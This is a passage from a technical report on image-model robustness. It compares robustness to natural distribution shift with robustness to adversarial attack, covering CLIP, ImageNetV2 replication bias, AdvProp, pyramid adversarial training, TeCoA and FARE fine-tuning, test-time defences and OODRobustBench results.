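and ρ is again the measured accuracy minus the baseline. If w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.5, the formula predicts 43% for both models in the example, so neither has any effective robustness.

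To fit this plane, they trained networks on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC or LAION, and on mixtures of ImageNet and one of the other two. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so they built the second reference set by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The plane fits far better than a line when the models differ in training data. For the comparison with LAION, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane.

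CLIP's advantage almost disappears under this measure. These are average values of ρ in points over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

| CLIP models | ρ, ImageNet as the only reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC by Shi and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION by Shi and colleagues | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Public OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

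Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. The OpenCLIP models are an exception on ImageNet-R, where their ρ is still 7.49 points, down from 39.80 with one reference set.

This weakens one argument for separation. If CLIP is no more robust to shift than its accuracy on both sources predicts, it is not an example of a robust model that is easy to attack. However, the second reference set may remove too much. LAION contains many paintings and sketches, so a baseline that includes accuracy on LAION pictures counts some skill with paintings and sketches as ordinary accuracy. The two-reference ρ measures whether CLIP does better than its training data would lead us to expect, not how many drawings it recognises. On that simpler measure, CLIP improves greatly without becoming harder to attack.

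The method also requires knowing each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but their networks would be ideal for testing both kinds of robustness together, because the training data of each is known and varies in steps from one source to another. If the distance to the nearest error stayed the same across those steps while accuracy on drawings rose, the separation would no longer depend on the choice of baseline.

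### How ImageNetV2 became harder than intended

ImageNetV2 provides the clearest evidence that adversarial training doesn't help with new photographs, but the way it was built was flawed. Recht and colleagues wanted pictures as easy to recognise as those in ImageNet. They measured ease of recognition by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who accept a picture as an example of its class, and chose new pictures with the same frequencies as ImageNet's.

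*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why this did not quite work. About ten annotators saw each picture, so the measured frequency depends partly on chance. Most candidate pictures from Flickr were worse examples than the pictures in ImageNet, which had already passed a filter. If seven out of ten annotators accept a Flickr candidate and seven out of ten accept an ImageNet picture, the candidate is therefore more likely than the ImageNet picture to be a poor example that scored well by chance.

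They worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. With n annotators per picture, the new test set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pictures. Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidate pictures. If both are 2, the share that resembles unfiltered pictures is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with 40.

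Engstrom and colleagues then showed pictures from both sets to new annotators, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas in the original measurements it was slightly higher for ImageNetV2. The models they tested were on average 11.7 points less accurate on ImageNetV2. Correcting for selection frequency with the new measurements reduced the drop to 5.7 points, and removing the chance error that remained even with 40 annotators reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. So harder pictures account for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

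For comparisons between models, the size of the drop matters less than whether the correction changes their positions relative to the line. The corrected accuracies still lie on a line, but its slope is 1.01 instead of 1.13, so weaker models get a larger correction. If one model is 14 points less accurate than another on ImageNet, its correction is about 1.7 points larger. Adversarially trained models probably get the same correction as ordinary models of equal clean accuracy, which would leave their ρ unchanged, but this is untested because Engstrom and colleagues did not report on them separately.

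The flaw does weaken a null result on ImageNetV2 as evidence. If only 3.6 points of the drop come from anything other than harder pictures, a training method that eliminated that part of the drop would gain only about 3.6 points. ObjectNet and the other larger shifts therefore deserve more weight than the close linear fit on ImageNetV2 suggests. Recomputing ρ for adversarially trained models with the corrected selection frequencies would take little compute, since it needs no new training.

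### Errors in the attacks

Weak attacks overstate adversarial robustness, and the AutoAttack retests showed that the error is much larger for some models than for others. Such uneven errors can distort the correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift. A model that only appears to resist attack, and does no better on new photographs, would look like evidence that the two are separate.

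If the measurement errors are unrelated to anything else, we can bound how much they weaken a correlation. Let q be the share of the variation in measured robustness that reflects real differences. Random error multiplies every correlation by √q, so no correlation can be larger than √q. The attack scores from Taori and colleagues had a correlation of 0.84 with ρ on neighbouring video frames, so their √q is at least 0.84. ρ on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness to brightened pictures, so its √q is at least 0.56. The measured correlation between the attack scores and ρ on ImageNetV2 is therefore at least 0.84 × 0.56, or 47%, of its true value. The measured value of −0.05 would then correspond to a true correlation no stronger than −0.11.

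Some of the 0.84 comes from the large difference between adversarially trained models and the rest, so the attacks could still be unreliable among ordinary models. Chance could also hide a weak correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, given the number of models and how closely related many of them are. But a strong correlation is very hard to reconcile with the figures.

Some defences appear robust only because they hide their gradients, but the main comparisons use standard adversarial training instead. The AdvProp figures are less reliable because they come from plain PGD attacks with small perturbation budgets, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.

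The type of attack can also change which model appears more robust, as the transfer attacks on CLIP showed. Running AutoAttack at several small budgets on the 204 models would resolve most of these doubts.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Some disagreements come from how studies use the term "adversarial robustness". *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and reported that adversarial robustness grows with the amount of training data. That seems to contradict the evidence that varied data helps with natural shift but not with attacks.

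The six kinds of attack in that study are random changes of colour and brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the picture, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. None of them uses gradients, limits the size of the change, or searches for the change that fools a particular model. In this report's terms, they are mostly synthetic shifts, with one natural shift.

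The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six kinds. With x for the number of training pictures, the fitted trend is

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(x)

so ten times as much data lowers the rate by about 3 points. Models with more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included model size in the fit, ten times as much data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.5. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, the predicted improvement is 13.5 points with the simple trend and 2.0 points at a fixed model size.

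The benefit of data is also greatest where it should be under the separate-properties view. As the amount of data grew, the success rate fell much more steeply on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this is because large collections already contain paintings and other renditions but little blur or artificial noise. Part of the fall on ImageNet-R may also reflect higher clean accuracy, because they estimate the success rate there from the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy. This ratio has the same weakness as the ObjectNet ratios discussed earlier.

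The two meanings of robustness give opposite results for DINOv2. Its largest version was the most robust of the 36 models by the first measure, with the lowest average success rate, 10.3%. But in the tests by Belousov and colleagues, which used the second measure, PGD reduced a DINOv2 model's classification accuracy to zero.

In an experiment closer to adversarial training, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s further on pictures covered with geometric patterns. This raised accuracy from 26% to 87% on a ten-class test with the heaviest patterns. The networks also performed well when the patterns had new shapes, sizes and rotations, but much worse when they had new colours. Even among these large, visible changes, the training protected against only some of those it had not included.

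Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing gradient-based attacks next to see whether the trend with data holds. Such a test would need to use very small perturbations or measure distances to the nearest error, because nearly all 36 models would probably score close to zero at 4/255.

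## Can one model have both

A model can have both kinds of robustness, even though having one doesn't guarantee the other. Of the two made-up classifiers, model A failed when the background changed and model B failed under attack. A classifier that relied on one large feature that always matched the label, such as the shape of a chair, would have neither weakness. So real networks may have one kind of robustness without the other only because of how people have trained them. Several attempts to train for both help to test this.

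### Attacks as extra training pictures

Standard adversarial training uses only attacked pictures, and it lowers the network's accuracy on clean ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that this happens because attacked pictures have different statistics from clean ones. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. When a batch mixes clean and attacked pictures, the mean and standard deviation suit neither kind.

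Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights between them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a clean batch, with the network using the second set of layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean pictures with the first set and on the attacked pictures with the second.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer drops the second set of layers. With AdvProp, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 rose from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, and its mean corruption error fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Training on the same mixture with only one set of layers gave 85.1%, 40.4% and 56.0. For this large network, adding attacked pictures accounts for nearly all of the gain on clean pictures, while the separate layers account for roughly half or more of the gain on the harder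 sets. The separate layers matter more for smaller networks. A ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy with one set and gained 0.4 with two.

AdvProp also did well on paintings and toys in the comparison by Taori and colleagues. But Xie and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy, not as a defence, and they report no results under attack. There is some reason to expect only modest protection, because the PGD attacks used in training target the network with its second set of layers, whereas users run it with the first. The two versions differ even in their accuracy on clean pictures (85.2% against 83.3% for EfficientNet-B7). AdvProp models kept about 50% accuracy under PGD attacks in the tests by Taori and colleagues, but those attacks were mild. Running AutoAttack at 4/255 on both versions of the same network would show how much protection remains without the second set.

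Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not carry over to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, found a substitute in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They switch off the same parts for a clean picture and its attacked copy. They also changed the attack, because a large budget for single pixels can destroy the object, while a large change in brightness leaves it recognisable. Their attacker works at three scales:

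x_adv = clip( x + 20·δ₃₂ + 10·δ₁₆ + δ₁ )

Here δ₁ can change every pixel value separately, δ₁₆ has to change whole squares of 16 by 16 pixels by the same amount, and δ₃₂ does the same for squares of 32 by 32. No entry in any δ may exceed 6/255, so the attacker can shift a large square by up to 120/255 but a single pixel value within it by only a further 6/255 at the finest scale. The clip function keeps the result within the normal range of pixel values. These are accuracies in per cent for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet:

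| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 67.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| Random changes at three scales | 80.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| Attacks on single pixels | 80.4 | 68.8 | 30.1 | 45.4 | 34.4 |
| Attacks at three scales | 81.7 | 70.8 | 32.9 | 47.7 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary, then larger pictures | 81.4 | 70.1 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 28.1 |

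Random changes of the same form bring little of the gain, so the search for damaging changes matters. The last row is an ordinary network that continued its training on 384 by 384 pixel pictures. It is a useful comparison because its clean accuracy is within 0.3 points of that of the network trained with attacks at three scales. On ImageNetV2 the two are less than a point apart. The network trained with attacks leads by almost 10 points on renditions and almost 9 on sketches, which clean accuracy can't explain. The ordinary network is ahead on ObjectNet, perhaps because larger pictures help with small objects. These results roughly fit the view that the effect depends on the kind of shift, and here the gains come without any loss of clean accuracy.

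However, Herrmann and colleagues write that they, like the developers of AdvProp, are not concerned with adversarial robustness. Both methods use attacks as data augmentation. Their results show that training on attacks can improve accuracy on some natural shifts and on clean pictures at once, but not that the resulting networks withstand a strong attack. Training also takes more computation, because a five-step attack adds five passes through the network to every training step and the attacked copy needs one more. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) puts the total computation at up to seven times that of standard training.

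### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

Another approach starts with a model that already copes with many natural shifts and tries to make it harder to attack. CLIP is the obvious candidate, since without any defense it misclassifies almost every picture attacked at a budget of 2/255. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of continuing CLIP's training on attacked ImageNet pictures. Both change only the image encoder f, not the text encoder g.

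The older method, TeCoA, came from Mao and colleagues. It uses the class names: an attacked picture should still match the name of its own class better than the other names. With t_k for the text that names class k, the aim is

minimise over f: average of { max over permitted δ of −ln [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_k))) ] }

Ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings as the last layer has a weakness, which is that its loss includes only the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Nothing in the loss prevents the encoder from changing the embeddings of other images, such as satellite scenes or car models, so that they no longer match the text embeddings of their own names.

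FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels or texts. It asks the new encoder to place an attacked picture where the original encoder f₀ placed the clean one:

minimise over f: average of { max over permitted δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² }

FARE comes with a proof that, for any text, the cosine between the image and text embeddings changes by at most 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖, so an encoder f that stays close to the original f₀ also keeps CLIP's ability to recognise new classes. The guarantee is rather loose. If an embedding moves by 2.5% of its length, the bound allows the cosine to change by up to 0.05, a large difference for CLIP. How well FARE preserves accuracy therefore has to be measured.

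Both methods need only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP itself. The test used the first two attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. The number after each method is its training budget in steps of 1/255, and each cell gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and then under an attack of 4/255:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of 13 datasets other than ImageNet |
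|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 | 87.9 / 0.0 | 59.6 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 80.2 / 37.3 | 80.1 / 36.7 | 58.4 / 32.8 | 60.0 / 27.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 74.2 / 16.6 | 85.5 / 25.6 | 59.7 / 22.5 | 67.0 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 75.2 / 44.3 | 74.3 / 41.9 | 54.2 / 34.2 | 54.2 / 31.9 |
| FARE, 4 | 70.4 / 33.3 | 80.2 / 40.6 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 61.1 / 32.4 |

FARE with the larger budget loses 7.7 points of accuracy on renditions and 2.9 on sketches, but its accuracy under attack rises from zero to 41% on renditions and 31% on sketches. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 36% on renditions without an attack, which is lower than this encoder's score under attack. This is good evidence that one set of weights can have much of both kinds of robustness. CLIP does well on renditions largely because it was trained on them, but fine-tuning could have destroyed that ability and instead preserved most of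 it.

The losses are much larger than average on tasks that are far from ImageNet. FARE's accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, and TeCoA's accuracy on car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. TeCoA with the smaller budget gained 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet but lost 8 on renditions, the same pattern that Radford and colleagues found when they fitted a new last layer.

FARE's small lead over TeCoA under the 4/255 attack (32.4% against 31.9%) is not a real advantage, because it comes mostly from one of the 13 datasets. That dataset contains tissue images with two possible labels, and FARE scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% with one, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Without that dataset, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE's advantage is that it keeps more clean accuracy, which matters when another model uses the encoder.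 Switching LLaVA to FARE's encoder lowered its average score on four captioning and question tasks from 76.2 to 65.0 without an attack and raised it from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack. With TeCoA's encoder, the scores were 55.2 and 24.0.

Later methods have improved on both TeCoA and FARE. In the AutoAttack tests of *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), the paper's own method averages 43.9% over 15 datasets, compared with 37.6% for TeCoA and 37.2% for FARE. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher clean accuracy for its method than for either TeCoA or FARE on nearly every dataset it tests. So the loss of clean accuracy that Schlarmann and colleagues measured in 2024 can be reduced.

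### Defending CLIP only at test time

If fine-tuning costs accuracy, it would be attractive to leave CLIP alone and repair each attacked picture as it arrives. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked pictures are oddly stable. They add a little random noise n to a picture and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

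τ is unusually small for pictures that PGD has attacked. When it is below 0.2, the defence applies a "counterattack", which uses two gradient steps to change the picture by up to 4/255 and move its embedding as far as possible from where the attacker put it. When τ is larger, the defence only adds the noise. The method needs no training, and across 16 datasets Xing and colleagues found consistent gains over earlier test-time defences without noticeable harm to clean accuracy.

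These gains are difficult to compare with those of TeCoA and FARE. Xing and colleagues focus on attacks that maximise CLIP's classification loss, and these attacks produce, as a by-product, the stability that triggers the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for a change that fools CLIP while keeping τ above 0.2, or include the counterattack in the search. Xing and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks have got around earlier test-time defences. Measuring the system's robustness would require an attack on the whole system, including the counterattack. Until a test-time defence has withstood such an attack, it is safer to treat its gains as an upper limit.

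### Larger models and web-scale data

The loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training might partly reflect small networks and small datasets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by adversarially training very large vision transformers on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion captioned images. To save compute, they used attacks of two or three steps and trained mostly on small images, with 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, followed by 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336.

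Wang and colleagues' largest model, a ViT-g/14, has a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 71.0% with the usual L-infinity budget, 70.4% with L2 and 46.7% with L1. They report that these figures are 11 to 14 points above the previous records. The robust models that Bunzel examined average 46.7% under attack, and their normally trained counterparts average 81.6% on clean images. At this scale, an adversarially trained model can therefore be more accurate on ordinary photographs than many undefended models. Much of the older trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to attack was evidently due to limited resources.

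The effect on accuracy under natural shift is less clear. If the model lies near the line for ImageNetV2, as earlier adversarially trained networks do, it should score about 73 or 74% there, well above the 63% of an ordinary ResNet-50. That gain would come entirely from better clean accuracy, not from robustness to the shift itself. Web pictures also include many styles, which would help with renditions whether or not the training included attacks. The right comparison would be a ViT-g/14 trained on the same pictures without attacks.

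Few groups can afford training on this scale. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, still describe adversarial training on ImageNet as challenging and say that earlier attempts to improve it with synthetic images had limited success. Most people who need a robust model start from someone else's pretrained model, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which choices matter in that case. It adversarially fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, with two versions of the loss and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All the training attacks use an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The tests add L1 and L2 attacks and 11 common corruptions, none of which the networks saw in training.

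Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, despite the popularity of transformers. Adversarially pretrained networks were clearly the better starting point when little computation was available for fine-tuning, but less so for larger networks. Updating all the weights worked better than training only a new last layer.

"Generalization" in that study means resisting new kinds of synthetic change, so the results don't show which of these networks would perform well on new photographs. The paper discusses this limitation, citing the weak link that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness and a 2021 result that the link strengthens when the tests cover a broad range of synthetic changes. The study's networks have at most about 90 million parameters, so its advice may not apply to models as large as the ViT-g/14.

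### Attacking pictures that have also shifted

An attacker may alter an image that already differs from the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much adversarial robustness models keep in this situation in *OODRobustBench*. They ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 adversarially trained models, 187 of them from published work. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for each dataset they attacked images from four natural shifts and 15 corruptions. Their attack, MM5, gives results similar to AutoAttack's and is about 32 times as fast. The L-infinity budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

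Adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet under distribution shift. For most shifts, though, adversarial accuracy on the shifted images was predictable from adversarial accuracy on the original ones, with a nearly linear relationship (R² above 0.9). Recht and colleagues had found a similar relationship for clean accuracy.

The fit was much weaker for CIFAR10-R (the CIFAR-10 version of the renditions), ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. Some models also did not follow the pattern. Under Gaussian noise, adversarial accuracy fell by 9 points on average but by 46 points for a model trained with the HAT method.

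Li and colleagues also found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 between adversarial accuracy on ordinary images and clean accuracy on shifted ones, and a weak correlation on ImageNet. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the two properties are separate. Their models all have substantial resistance to attack, so the result avoids the problem of undefended models scoring near zero.

The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The shifted scores average the natural shifts and the corruptions, weighting the two groups equally. CARD-Deck led a public ranking for accuracy on corruptions. BDM and AS are the two most robust models under attack, and AS combines two networks.

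| Model | Ordinary pictures | Shifted pictures | Ordinary pictures, attacked | Shifted pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AS | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 |
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

CARD-Deck is another model that handles shifted images well but has almost no resistance to attack. AS scores only 4.5 points lower than CARD-Deck on shifted images and 68.5 points higher under attack. So on CIFAR-10, it is possible to have both kinds of robustness with little loss of accuracy, although this takes two large networks.

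Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more adversarial accuracy under shift, since BDM drops by 26 points here and the ResNet-18 by 19. Proportionally, though, BDM loses slightly less, keeping 63% of its adversarial accuracy compared with 61% for the ResNet-18.

Part of each drop also comes from shifted pictures that the model mislabels even without an attack, since these count as errors under attack too. Of the pictures that BDM labels correctly without an attack, 76% stay correct under attack on the ordinary set and 58% on the shifted sets. This weaker resistance to attack accounts for only about half of BDM's total loss under shift. For the FARE encoder with the larger budget, the same calculation gives 47% on ImageNet, 51% on renditions and 54% on sketches, so its resistance did not weaken on those two shifts. Some of the difference between BDM and FARE may arise because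 the averages in *OODRobustBench* include fog and contrast, on which adversarial training does badly.

By extending their fitted lines, Li and colleagues predict that a model with 100% adversarial accuracy on ordinary pictures would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. Even the web-scale ViT-g/14, with 71% adversarial accuracy on ordinary pictures, would stay below 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. These ceilings partly follow from fitting straight lines to plain percentages, because any rising line on a logit scale leads to 100% on both sets. The slope in the range where models lie is better evidence. For fog on ImageNet it is about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points under attack on ordinary pictures brings only about one point in fog.

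Li and colleagues found that extra training data, newer architectures and larger models raised adversarial accuracy on shifted images by more than the linear trend predicts. Most of the advanced data augmentation methods they tried raised it by less than the trend predicts.

The best current models are therefore fairly robust to attacks and to natural shift separately, but much less robust when both affect the same image. Large-scale adversarial training gives 84% clean accuracy and 71% under attack on ImageNet, but few groups have the computing power it needs. Fine-tuning CLIP takes little computation, but it lowers accuracy by 2 to 14 points on renditions, by up to 5 on sketches, and by far more on some specialised tasks. Under attack on shifted images, the highest accuracies in these comparisons are 44% on CIFAR-10, 42% on renditions and 34% on sketches.
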